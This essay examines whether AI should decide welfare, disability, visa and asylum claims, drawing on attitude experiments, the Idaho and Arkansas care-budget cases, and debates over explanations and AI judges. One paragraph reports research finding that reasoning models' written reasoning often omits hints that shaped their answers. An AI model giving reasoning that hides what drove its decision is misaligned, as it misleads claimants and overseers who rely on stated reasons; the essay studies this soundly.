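The John Smith experiments suggest that people would object less to an AI judge if they thought it was accurate, while the hiring experiment suggests that greater accuracy wouldn't make them want an appeal any less. Both can be true, because the warehouse worker could prefer a human judge because she expects a human to make fewer mistakes, and want to be able to appeal either judge's decision for some other reason. In the larger John Smith experiment, a hearing raised ratings by a similar amount whether John faced a human or an AI, which also suggests that people value some procedures no matter who decides.

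The findings conflict more seriously over why people want a human to decide. Applicants in the hiring experiment wanted a human to decide even though the stated error rate applied to the whole system, so a human would not have lowered it. If they believed the stated rates, something other than accuracy explains their preference. But participants in the John Smith experiments didn't fully believe the statement that the algorithm was highly accurate, and the applicants may have been equally sceptical.

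The hiring experiment is probably better evidence on this question, because the researchers assigned the error rates at random instead of relying on beliefs that people reported afterwards. It also shows roughly how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. An AI that decided alone and wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants would be about as popular as a system that wrongly rejected 30 percent but left the decision to a human. Enough extra accuracy can therefore make up for the loss of a human decider, even if people would still rather have both.

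The results on brief review don't fit either explanation well. If people wanted a human to catch mistakes, or to listen and understand, they should have preferred a judge who studied the case to one who glanced at it. Perhaps they mainly want a person to take responsibility for the decision, or assume that a human would notice anything badly wrong.

Some people may also care less about who decides than these averages imply. Henning and Langenbach cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions, including decisions about university admissions. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment on policing, participants judged an officer's decision about equally unbiased in the algorithm and human conditions, but much less biased when it turned out well. John Smith lost every case, so his story may exaggerate how much people would mind an AI that usually paid them.

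### What welfare claimants think

Claimants have more reason than the general public to care who decides. For *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, including many benefit recipients. In the first study, they told American participants that officials took eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly refuse more people. Participants rated their preference between an official and the AI on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they would accept another 2.4 percentage points of wrongful refusals for each week saved.

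Claimants were about 6 points less willing on the scale than other people to let the AI decide. The difference was much the same in Britain, where about half of the sample received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as officials, British participants still leaned slightly towards officials, with an average answer of 45.

People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be to accept the AI. In Britain they did so even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that consulted the general public would therefore overestimate claimants' support for the AI. In a third study, with 800 Americans, claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising, since claimants are the ones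 who wait, but they may have worried more about being refused quickly than about waiting for an answer.

Telling the British participants that they could seek redress after a wrongful refusal did not significantly change their answers, while the option to appeal made a large difference to the job seekers. The job seekers often compared a system that allowed an appeal with one that didn't, which would have drawn their attention to the appeal. The British participants saw only one version, and many may have assumed that anyone can appeal against a benefits decision.

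### Real stakes, better AI and experience

Dong and colleagues surveyed real claimants, but asked them about imaginary decisions. None of these experiments, including those published in 2026, measured how people felt after a human or an AI had decided their own claim. A real refusal may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. She could react more strongly to it than to an imaginary one, or she might care so much about the money that who made the decision hardly mattered.

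The experiments also provide little evidence about how people would react to an AI they knew was more accurate than a judge. John's algorithm and his judge were both supposed to be very accurate. In Dong and colleagues' comparisons with officials, the AI was never more accurate than the officials. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) came closer to testing this. About 9,000 people chose between pairs of deciders, human or algorithmic, for bail or bank loans, and the researchers varied each decider's record. Overall, people cared most about results such as the share of borrowers who later defaulted, and least about whether error rates were equal for White people and minorities. But they were choosing a decider for other people, using made-up records. A claimant who had seen independent audits of an agency's AI might trust its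 record more, or might still think her own case was an exception.

Attitudes may also change as people gain experience with AI. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the hearing they described involved a computer that transcribed John's words. A current AI could ask him about the smudge and respond to his answers. The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed in 2026 still strongly preferred human involvement, and there was little evidence that this preference depended on whether an AI had evaluated them before. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how a person's attitude changes after an AI decides their claim.

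Experience with AI could improve or worsen people's attitudes toward it. Someone who received a correct grant within a week might happily use the AI again, but Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Even a very accurate AI would give some claimants reason to distrust it, and they would probably tell others.

An agency would have trouble detecting this distrust from application numbers. About 8 percent of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. That share could well be higher among benefits claimants, who can't take their claims to another agency.

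## Notice, reasons and the chance to contest

A claimant who distrusts an agency's AI can still ask the agency to explain its decision and reconsider it. Notice means she learns what the agency proposes, and why, before the decision takes effect. Reasons are the agency's justification for the decision once it has been made. The chance to contest lets her challenge the facts, the rule or the method before someone who can change the result. An agency can offer one of these without the others, as Michigan did when it allowed appeals against accusations that some people had never seen.

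Notice, reasons and the chance to contest all help to catch mistakes, but each would still have some value if an agency never made any. Notice gives someone who is about to lose ten hours of care a week time to arrange other help, even if the cut is correct. Reasons show her what would have to change for her to qualify next year. The chance to contest would still let her argue that the rule itself is unlawful or unwise, because an AI can apply a bad rule accurately.

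### Care budgets in Idaho

In Idaho, Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for home care for some adults with developmental disabilities. Each year an assessor visits and records how much help the person needs with things like eating, dressing and using the toilet. Software then turns the answers into a budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation for one woman. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made several other adjustments.

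The state had changed the formula in July 2011. The old formula had a starting sum of $54,965.65. The new one considered people's living situations but no longer counted whether they needed help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn, some by more than half, according to Courthouse News. The state notified each person of the new figure and mentioned an assessment and a file review, but didn't explain why the figure had dropped. Twelve people sued in January 2012.

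In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the plaintiffs and held that an agency must give its reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The state had argued that nobody had lost anything yet, because an appeal might raise the budget. The judges thought it illogical to deny people the notice they needed to prepare for a hearing because they had a right to that hearing.

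The state had also offered to attach each person's assessment and budget calculation to the notice. The trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, rejected this because it still didn't explain why a budget had changed. A woman could have every number in front of her and not know whether her needs had changed, the assessor had rated the same needs differently, or the state had altered the formula. She would have to argue something different in each case, using different information:

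| What she disputes | Example | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The assessor overestimated how well she can dress herself | The assessor's scores and notes |
| The rule | Officials will raise a budget only for "health and safety" | A written definition |
| The method | The formula ignores her need for help with mobility | The formula, its data and any tests of it |

### What the lawsuit uncovered

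The formula rested on very poor data. The state started with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, lost many more to mismatched identity numbers and missing information, and used the remaining 733. One record gave a person's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of people too little, but they had never checked the actual number. Staff had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reviewed by hand. People with unusually low budgets were probably the most likely to get a review, so the formula's overall error rate may have been much lower. The state had since abolished these reviews.

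The remaining appeals were hard to use. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they didn't explain their refusals. Hearing officers could send a case back but couldn't change the budget themselves. The state also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright. Assessors copied scores by hand from many of its pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

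Many people couldn't have used the booklet without help anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho noted that 859 participants had no guardian and didn't live with a close relative. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could handle an appeal alone and that most couldn't read the notice.

Winmill held in 2016 that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process. He ordered the state to plan how it would improve and regularly test the formula, to define "health and safety", and to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet. He also required the state to find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, which probably mattered most to people who could not have understood even a clear notice.

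Disclosure then caused further problems. Idaho settled the case and chose a new assessment from another publisher, which refused to let claimants see the scoring manual. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), a magistrate judge found that the assessment was a "black box" to claimants without the manual, and wouldn't let the state withhold it entirely. The publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the same court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the state in contempt for missing its deadline to replace the formula. The state has had to go back to "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

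Fourteen years after the lawsuit began, Idaho had no new formula, but the settlement let people keep their budgets from before the 2011 cuts if those were higher. In the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*, the claimants' lawyers valued the restored care at about $30 million a year. The state could have avoided the second dispute by buying an assessment whose manual it was allowed to show claimants.

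### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. From 2016, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. Each group had a fixed number of hours. Claimants in the resulting case estimated that the change cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

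Calo and Citron (2020) report in *The Automated Administrative State* that the system reduced care for an amputee because he had "no foot problems". A nurse visiting him at home would hardly have made that mistake. In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked and had missed errors that the claimants' side found.

The claimants won mainly on a different point, that the agency hadn't given the public adequate notice before adopting the algorithm. A state judge barred the algorithm on that ground in May 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The same week, legislators approved an emergency rule allowing it. Federal officials also refused to let nurses decide again because they wouldn't approve a "subjective methodology", the newspaper reported. An agency that loses because it gave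 inadequate notice may therefore be able to give proper notice and keep using the same rule.

### Technological due process and its successors

US agencies have traditionally let the public comment when they make general rules, and given people notice and a hearing when they decide individual cases. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automated systems did both jobs without either set of safeguards. Programmers changed rules when they translated them into code, often without meaning to. Calo and Citron give the example of Colorado's benefits system, which used more than 900 rules that the public never had a chance to comment on. One rule made staff ask applicants whether they were "beggars", though no law required the question.

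Citron also saw a problem with the Mathews test, because working out how a computer system reaches its decisions is expensive and the benefit in any one hearing is small. In the Idaho case, Winmill awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 for four years of work, and wrote that understanding the formula had been crucial to their arguments. No court would order a state to spend that much on one person's hearing over a $10,000 cut, but spread over about 3,600 people in the programme, it came to $111 each. A test that weighs costs and benefits one claimant at a time can therefore reject an investigation that is well worth making for all of them together.

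Like Mashaw, Citron wanted agencies to look for their own errors. She also wanted meaningful notice and more open rules. Most of her examples were systems whose rules people had written, so an agency could in principle list the rules behind a decision. Many newer AI models don't contain written rules that an agency could list.

Law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin want governments to use "interpretable" models, which show the factors behind a prediction and the weight of each. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises Garrett's argument that a government using a black box can't give proper notice, because nobody can tell the person affected what counted against her. Garrett says interpretable models perform just as well as black boxes, and he also wants governments to test systems before using them.

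Idaho's formula only added and subtracted, so it was about as interpretable as a model can be, but people still couldn't challenge it. The state hid the scoring materials and never checked the results. Testing the formula in advance might have helped people more than simplifying it. Interpretable models are also most likely to match the accuracy of black-box models when the data already come as scores or categories. Listing the weights behind a language model's reading of a 1,000-page medical file is much harder.

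*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) updates Citron's concern about hidden rules. Under its proposal, an agency would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and would have to follow a public process whenever an update amounted to changing a rule. Idaho's new starting sum and Arkansas's switch to 23 groups would both seem to require that process. Updates that nobody intended as a change of policy would be harder to judge, such as a new version of a language model that applies "good cause" a little more strictly. An agency could detect such changes by running the old and new versions on the same past claims.

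European law puts more weight on explanations to the individual. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, describe two rights to an explanation. EU data protection law lets people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, and the AI Act extends a similar right to some systems that only assist a human decision-maker. The EU's top court has said that the first right exists mainly to let people contest decisions. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who argued in 2021 for a right to contest AI decisions, called contesting without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor".

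But the law leaves open what an explanation must contain. A general explanation describes how a system usually works, while a specific one gives the grounds for a particular decision. The amputee would have learned little from a description of the 23 groups, but could have immediately disputed the finding of "no foot problems". A claimant who thinks the whole method is flawed needs a general explanation. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour judging explanations partly by whether people can use them in practice. By that standard, Idaho's order to find each person a helper was as important as anything in the notices.

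### Whether AI-written reasons are reasons

Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, object that an explanation written by a language model may have little to do with why the claimant lost. They imagine a system that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. A simple version might deduct 50 points from someone who can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can manage just 300 feet. A claimant could contest those deductions. A system trained on a vast number of cases might find so many exceptions to exceptions that nobody could state its rule. If a chatbot then wrote an opinion in the style of earlier ones, the claimant would be responding to reasons that hadn't decided her case.

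This can do harm even when the result is right. Suppose the system refuses the warehouse worker because her condition isn't expected to last a year, but the letter gives a different reason, also true, that she can do light work. She might spend months collecting evidence about lifting and standing, then reapply and be refused again.

A common reply is that people also write their reasons after deciding. Staff at the disability hearing offices often draft a decision after the judge tells them the result. In the war crimes experiment, none of the human judges mentioned sympathy, though it seems to have swayed them. Pasquale and Malgieri argue that writing can change a judge's mind, for example when she rereads a statute and finds that she had misremembered it. That is a good argument for judges writing their own opinions, but it does less to defend opinions that their staff write for them.

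Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39 percent. Today's models are far more capable, but their written reasoning isn't necessarily more complete. In Priest's experiment with consumer complaints, changing only the writing style sometimes changed the remedy, and an AI would be unlikely to give a claimant's writing style as a reason for refusal.

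Courts can hold an agency to its stated reasons without determining what actually led to the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it, not on a better reason its lawyers found later. If this rule were applied to AI, a claimant could overturn a refusal by disproving the stated reason, even if the model had relied on something else. The agency could decide again on a different ground, but it would have to state that ground and let the claimant answer it.

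An agency could also test AI-written reasons by changing the facts they rely on and running the cases again, which it can't do with a judge. Suppose an AI refuses 1,000 claims on the ground that the claimant can do light work. The agency changes that fact in copies of the files and reruns them. If 950 of the refusals become grants, the stated reason usually explains the result. If only 400 do, the agency should find out why the other 600 claims are still refused. Some may have failed for two independent reasons, in which case the claimants' letters should have given both.

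Pasquale and Malgieri would go further and forbid automated refusals of any claim that is at all plausible, while allowing automated grants without individual reasons. This distinction makes sense because a claimant whose claim is granted has less to contest. Their objection to automated refusals is strongest when a system scores the claim and a separate program then writes the explanation. It is weaker when the system applies published rules step by step and tests show that changing a step changes the result.

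### Appeals that change the rules

Most successful appeals help only the person who brings them. Idaho's staff raised budgets one at a time without fixing the formula, and only a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the programme exposed the faulty data. The Ninth Circuit published its opinion, so people in other western states can rely on the same rule about notice. Australia's unpublished tribunal rulings against income averaging helped only the people who brought those cases. An agency can also keep a bad rule in place by conceding to everyone who challenges it. If a rule wrongs 10,000 people and the agency pays the 100 who appeal, the other 9,900 get nothing and no court considers the rule.

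Such challenges would still be needed if decisions were more accurate. The Dutch Council of State could drop its all-or-nothing reading of the childcare law only because people kept bringing cases. Open standards such as "good cause" also develop through disputes over new situations. If an AI settled each new situation by analogy with old ones and nobody appealed, the law would still develop, but without any court choosing its direction.

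Many people never appeal. Pasquale and Malgieri cite figures for about a million people who applied for disability insurance in 1998. The agency granted 36 percent of the claims at first and 59 percent in the end, so more than 200,000 people received benefits only after an initial refusal. In fiscal 2025, there were 648,000 requests for reconsideration. If the agency refused the same share of first claims that year as in 1998, it turned down about 1.5 million people, and the requests equalled about 43 percent of those refusals. Disability claimants can often find a lawyer who will work for a share of their back pay. People with less money at stake, or with no one to help them, are probably much less likely to appeal.

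Low appeal rates hinder the correction of individual mistakes more than the development of the law. A court needs only one good case to strike down a rule, but someone who does not appeal a wrongful refusal goes without the money. People who appeal are also unrepresentative of those the agency has wronged, so the law may develop around the problems of claimants with lawyers or determined relatives.

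Caputo argues that AI can explain technical material in plain terms and identify the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions, at much lower cost than human experts. A claimant could ask an AI what a refusal letter meant, which fact decided the case and what evidence might answer it, and then have it draft the appeal. An agency could search thousands of appeals for the same complaint. If three amputees appealed over its questions about feet, for example, it might notice that the questions were flawed. The claimant's AI could also misread the letter or encourage a hopeless appeal, but many claimants now have no adviser.

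Making appeals easier would require more staff to decide them. If AI help raised requests for disability hearings by 20 percent, the hearing offices would receive about 83,000 more cases a year. If each staff member completed 83 cases per working year, the offices would need about 1,000 more staff to keep up. Some claimants might decide not to appeal once they understood why they had lost, which would offset part of the increase.

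If an agency used the same AI model to decide both claims and appeals, an appeal could correct errors such as a missing document or a miscopied score. But a claimant who disputed the model's interpretation of the law would have little chance of changing it, because the model would probably apply the same interpretation of a term like "good cause" both times.

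## Whether the decision-maker must be human

An agency could partly solve this problem by using a different AI model for appeals. If both models also let claimants speak, answered their questions and gave reasons that held up under testing, claimants would have notice, voice, reasons and a way to contest decisions, although no human decided anything. Some legal scholars think this would still wrong claimants, while others think it might treat them better than officials do.

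Their arguments apply much more to some claims than to others, so it helps to keep three in mind. A woman who helped the police after someone stabbed her applies for a visa for crime victims, and her papers are in order. The warehouse worker's disability claim fails because the agency doesn't accept that her pain limits her as much as she says. A man seeking asylum says that police in his country tortured him, but he has no documents, so the result depends on whether the decision-maker believes him.

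### Judges who could be judged

A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be a defendant herself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this matters in a democracy because it makes judgment a form of self-rule. An AI can't change places with the person it judges. They write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants. They would reserve some decisions for humans even if machines produced better results.

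Their main example is the criminal jury. The argument carries over fairly well to the warehouse worker, whose judge could also injure her back. It fits asylum poorly, because the official who decides the man's claim will probably never need to seek asylum. If fair judgment required a judge who could end up in the same position as the person judged, most human asylum decisions would be unfair too.

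Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable for the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends without it. One such end might be restraint, since people hesitate to support harsh treatment that they could suffer themselves. If one AI decided everyone's disability claims, the voters, legislators and officials who controlled its rules would be subject to its decisions too, so they would have much the same reason for restraint as the juror.

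### Mercy, and rules that misfire

The juror can also spare a particular person, which the rule-makers can't. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Suppose an agency told its AI to halve the penalty for any claimant who had lied because she was behind on the rent. Every such claimant could then demand the reduction, which would make it a rule rather than an act of mercy.

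The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should care about compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges. He would have experts read rulings by humans and by an AI without knowing which were which. If they found the AI's rulings more compassionate, he would accept the AI. His view seems right for a claimant who wants a smaller penalty, but less so for one who wants somebody to forgive her.

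Benefits officials have little room for mercy in this sense. A disability judge may feel sorry for someone who can work, but the law doesn't let the judge award benefits for that reason.

The case for discretion is stronger when a rule produces a bad result, because nobody who writes a rule foresees every situation. Anyone who met a Dutch family that had to repay a whole year's childcare allowance over a small shortfall could see that this was absurd. A current AI could probably see it too, if asked whether the result served the purpose of the allowance. Yet human officials and judges applied the rule for years. A claimant in this position needs a decision-maker with the authority to make an exception, or at least a duty to report the problem to someone who can change the rule.

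A good reason to give humans the authority to make exceptions is that their mistakes affect fewer cases. If one official out of a thousand makes a bad exception, it affects only her own cases, and the agency can correct her. If the AI makes one, it will probably do the same in every similar case, which changes the agency's policy without anyone having decided to change it. The AI could still flag cases that look absurd.

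### Cold offices

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, expects AI to make government more accurate and consistent, but fears that it will lack feeling. He proposes that courts consider a right to human empathy instead of a right to a human decision. An AI could then decide claims, but the agency would have to provide people to listen to claimants and help them.

Human officials often treat people coldly too. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese quotes the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who writes that in mass adjudication a powerful stranger may go through someone's flaws, rank her in a few minutes and perhaps rule against her out of dislike. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might protect her dignity better. Some people would probably find it easier to describe incontinence or a suicide attempt to software than to a judge.

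But Huq compares the machine with a hurried official, and a disability hearing can be much better than that. If the warehouse worker would have had a patient judge, she loses something when an AI replaces that judge, no matter how many other claimants would have had a rude one.

Solum's objection to hearings that can't change anything also applies to Coglianese's proposal. To meet it, the listener would need at least the power to send the claim back with new facts or to suspend a refusal, which would give a human a share in the decision.

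### Predicting a judge's ruling

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines a Martian judge who knows physics so well that it can predict every word a human judge would write. The Martian orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer would be that particles were arranged so that a human judge's printer would have produced this order. That doesn't explain why Tom ought to pay, which is what he wanted to know. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI is in the same position because it relies on correlations, so although it may print excellent reasons, they are not the basis of its decision.

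Volokh thinks it doesn't matter how an AI judge reaches its result. He describes two AI judges: Hal, whose programmers have given it the rules of law, and Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and selects one by comparing them with precedents. Volokh would choose Robby if experts found its opinions more faithful to the law. He requires only that an AI judge give reasons that support its result, and observes that human judges often can't say with confidence how they reached theirs.

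Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that if supporting reasons were enough, a bystander could supply them after the decision, and adds that some cases have no right answer until a court decides them. In those cases, people can accept the court's choice partly because someone made it on the basis of reasons. This is a serious point about standards such as "good cause", where an agency chooses between lawful results, but it matters much less when the agency has simply recorded a claimant's wages as $200 too low.

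But current AI probably does more than predict what judges would do. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 followed the law much more reliably than the human judges. A system that only predicted those judges' rulings would have made many of their mistakes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that GPT-5 predicted what people would regard as correct. To do that, though, it had to work out what the rule required, which looks a lot like following the rule.

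He also sets a low standard for humans. A clerk who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because "the rule says so" is at least the right kind of answer. He is willing to assume that a machine fully understands its own judgments. If a machine understood a rule and changed its decisions whenever the rule changed, it would seem to lack nothing that the clerk has.

Even if he is right, AI could still do much of the work in benefits agencies. He suggests that correlations may be an acceptable basis for findings of fact, such as how long someone can sit. He also does not object to breathalysers, because the law, not the device, determines what drivers must do. Software that compares wages with a legal threshold might be acceptable for the same reason.

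### Someone to answer for the decision

An official who wrongly refuses a claim can apologise, explain herself or lose her job. An AI can produce an apology, but it has nothing at stake. The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* adds that a developer may retrain or replace an AI before anyone hears the appeal, while a human judge remains the same accountable person.

Replacing the AI mostly creates a record-keeping problem, since the agency could keep the old version and run the case again. Human judges also retire before some of their cases reach a higher court. Finding someone to blame is harder. The obvious candidates are the people who chose the system, tested it and kept it running. Australia's Royal Commission could question ministers and officials about Robodebt even though software had averaged people's incomes.

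That still leaves the warehouse worker without anyone who can answer for the refusal of her claim. If an AI decides 40,000 cases a month, the official in charge can answer for its error rate, but she won't know why a particular claimant lost. Having someone sign every decision wouldn't help if that person had no time to read the files, because she would take the blame for decisions she hadn't really made. It would be more honest to name one official who is responsible for the system, and to let a refused claimant ask another official to review the case and either change the decision or take responsibility for it.

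### A right to a better decision

Huq considered many of these arguments in 2020 and concluded that none justified a general right to a human decision, because people are opaque and biased too, and officials often act without giving reasons. If a machine is flawed, he thinks claimants are owed a better machine rather than a return to unreliable humans. He accepts that humans may still be better at making fundamental choices about values. He also suspects that the wish for human contact is partly a habit, and that today's children may not share it.

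Coglianese agrees, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better. His example is eBay's automated system for settling disputes, which apparently works so well that customers who have used it are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. The comparison is weak for benefits, because an eBay dispute usually involves much lower stakes than a decision that can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

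Huq's argument works well against a law requiring a human to decide every claim, but less well against a right that lets claimants choose a human decision-maker. Suppose an AI is wrong in 3 percent of cases and officials are wrong in 12 percent. If 2,000 out of 10,000 claimants chose an official, the agency would make about 180 more mistakes, all affecting people who had made that choice. One could reasonably let them take that risk, though they would also use staff time that others need. A right to human review after a refusal would avoid much of this extra work, because most people who got what they wanted from the AI would have no reason to use it.

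Huq and Volokh also disagree about what makes a decision "better." Huq includes due process, privacy and equality, so a more accurate decision isn't automatically a better one. For questions of law, Volokh proposes the more definite standard of whether the AI's opinions persuade. A panel of perhaps ten experts would compare the AI's opinions with those of ten average judges, without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge, since that is who it would replace.

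Volokh's AI judge would pick the result for which it could write the most persuasive opinion. That might work in a dispute about what the law means, but it could be dangerous in the warehouse worker's case. The doctor's note about her normal strength would make a refusal easy to justify, whereas a grant would have to rest on her word about the afternoons. Experts who read only the opinions might well prefer the refusal. Most benefits claims depend on facts, and Volokh says that fact-finding needs a different test.

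### Officials under political pressure

Sometimes an official's superiors want a particular answer. Frankel (2025), in *A Role for Artificial Intelligence in a Politicized Immigration World*, notes that the US government can dismiss immigration judges at will. He cites a report that it fired nearly 100 of about 700 in 2025, focusing on groups that included judges who granted asylum more often than average. Frankel argues that if an AI, which has no career to protect, made the first decisions, they should come out the same whichever party was in power. He also wants agencies to design AI around human dignity, so that it treats applicants as people who deserve respect and not as suspects.

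One of Frankel's main examples can also support the opposite conclusion. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used software to recommend whether to detain or release people. Officers could overrule it, but they did so only when it recommended release. The agency later changed the software, and according to a lawsuit the share of release recommendations fell from 47 percent to 3 percent. Frankel thinks the algorithm may have been doing fine until humans interfered. But those humans controlled the algorithm, and any government agency will control its own. A government that wants to grant fewer claims might need only to change an AI's settings once, whereas it has to replace human judges one by one, which people notice.

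Frankel would require such changes to go through public rulemaking and would have an independent committee review the system. These safeguards would help if the government respected them, but the government could still change the law that the AI applies. In 2018, 2021 and 2025, attorneys general reversed earlier rulings on whether some victims of domestic violence could qualify for asylum. An obedient AI would have followed every reversal immediately. A human judge would also have had to follow them, but might have looked harder for another lawful way to help a victim.

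### A visa, a bad back and an asylum claim

The visa for crime victims is the easiest of the three claims to automate. Every application must include a certificate from a law enforcement official confirming that the applicant helped, or was willing to help, with the investigation. If the application is genuine, she can receive permission to work before the final decision. Frankel reports that processing often takes more than two and a half years, although an official testified that the initial background checks could take 15 to 30 days. The applicant doesn't need mercy or have an accusation to answer, and she would probably prefer a work permit to an official's sympathy. Frankel would have the AI only recommend a decision, but it could reasonably grant the work permit itself. Officials would then check a sample of the permits it granted and decide any application it would not grant.

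The warehouse worker's claim is harder. Under Social Security's rules, the judge asks whether she has a medical condition that could cause her pain, and then how much the pain limits her. He may not reject her account solely because the medical tests don't support it. Since 2016 the agency has also told adjudicators that they are not judging the claimant's character. An AI could follow these rules, but it would be hard to find out how well it did. No scan shows how much she hurts, so an auditor would face the same uncertainty as the judge. The agency could check whether refused claimants later worked, but many people stay out of work for other reasons.

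The demand for a "better" decision is weaker in claims about pain, because nobody can reliably say whether a person or the AI judges them better. If the agency can't establish that the AI is more accurate, it has a weaker reason to override the claimant's interest in having a person hear her and answer for the result. She should be able to insist on a human decision before the refusal becomes final.

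In the asylum claim, accuracy is even harder to measure. The police who tortured the man won't confirm it, and if the agency wrongly sends him back, it may never hear what happened to him. US law allows the decision-maker to consider his demeanour, the plausibility of his story and its consistency. But Frankel points out that people often describe the same events differently each time, especially after trauma. The Department of Homeland Security has a tool that searches asylum applications for shared language that might indicate fraud, but two honest applicants could easily share phrases because they used the same translator.

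Frankel cites research that found asylum results depended more on the judge than on the facts. An AI could treat similar accounts alike, although it might make the same mistake about trauma in every case. The best reason to have a human decide is that a refusal often means the state thinks the claimant is lying about his own torture and may return him to the people he fears. Someone who has questioned him should have to take responsibility for that conclusion. It would be reasonable to let an AI grant the claim, or warn the judge that colleagues had believed similar accounts.

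### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards.

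A country can therefore automate benefits decisions by passing a law. Germany's social benefits code lets software decide alone if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. It also requires the agency to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the software would have missed, which would include the warehouse worker's afternoons.

The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 22 broadly. In 2023 it held that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, an AI's recommendation could count as the decision if officials nearly always followed it. In 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the court held that the company had to explain intelligibly how it had used the customer's data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

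The European Commission has proposed loosening these limits. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft of the member states' position had dropped the change. In October 2026, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the member states had agreed their position and would begin negotiating the final text. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

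The EU's AI Act adds duties for agencies and their suppliers, but no right to a human decision. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to help them examine asylum and visa applications. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

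These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that this date covers both migration and access to essential services.

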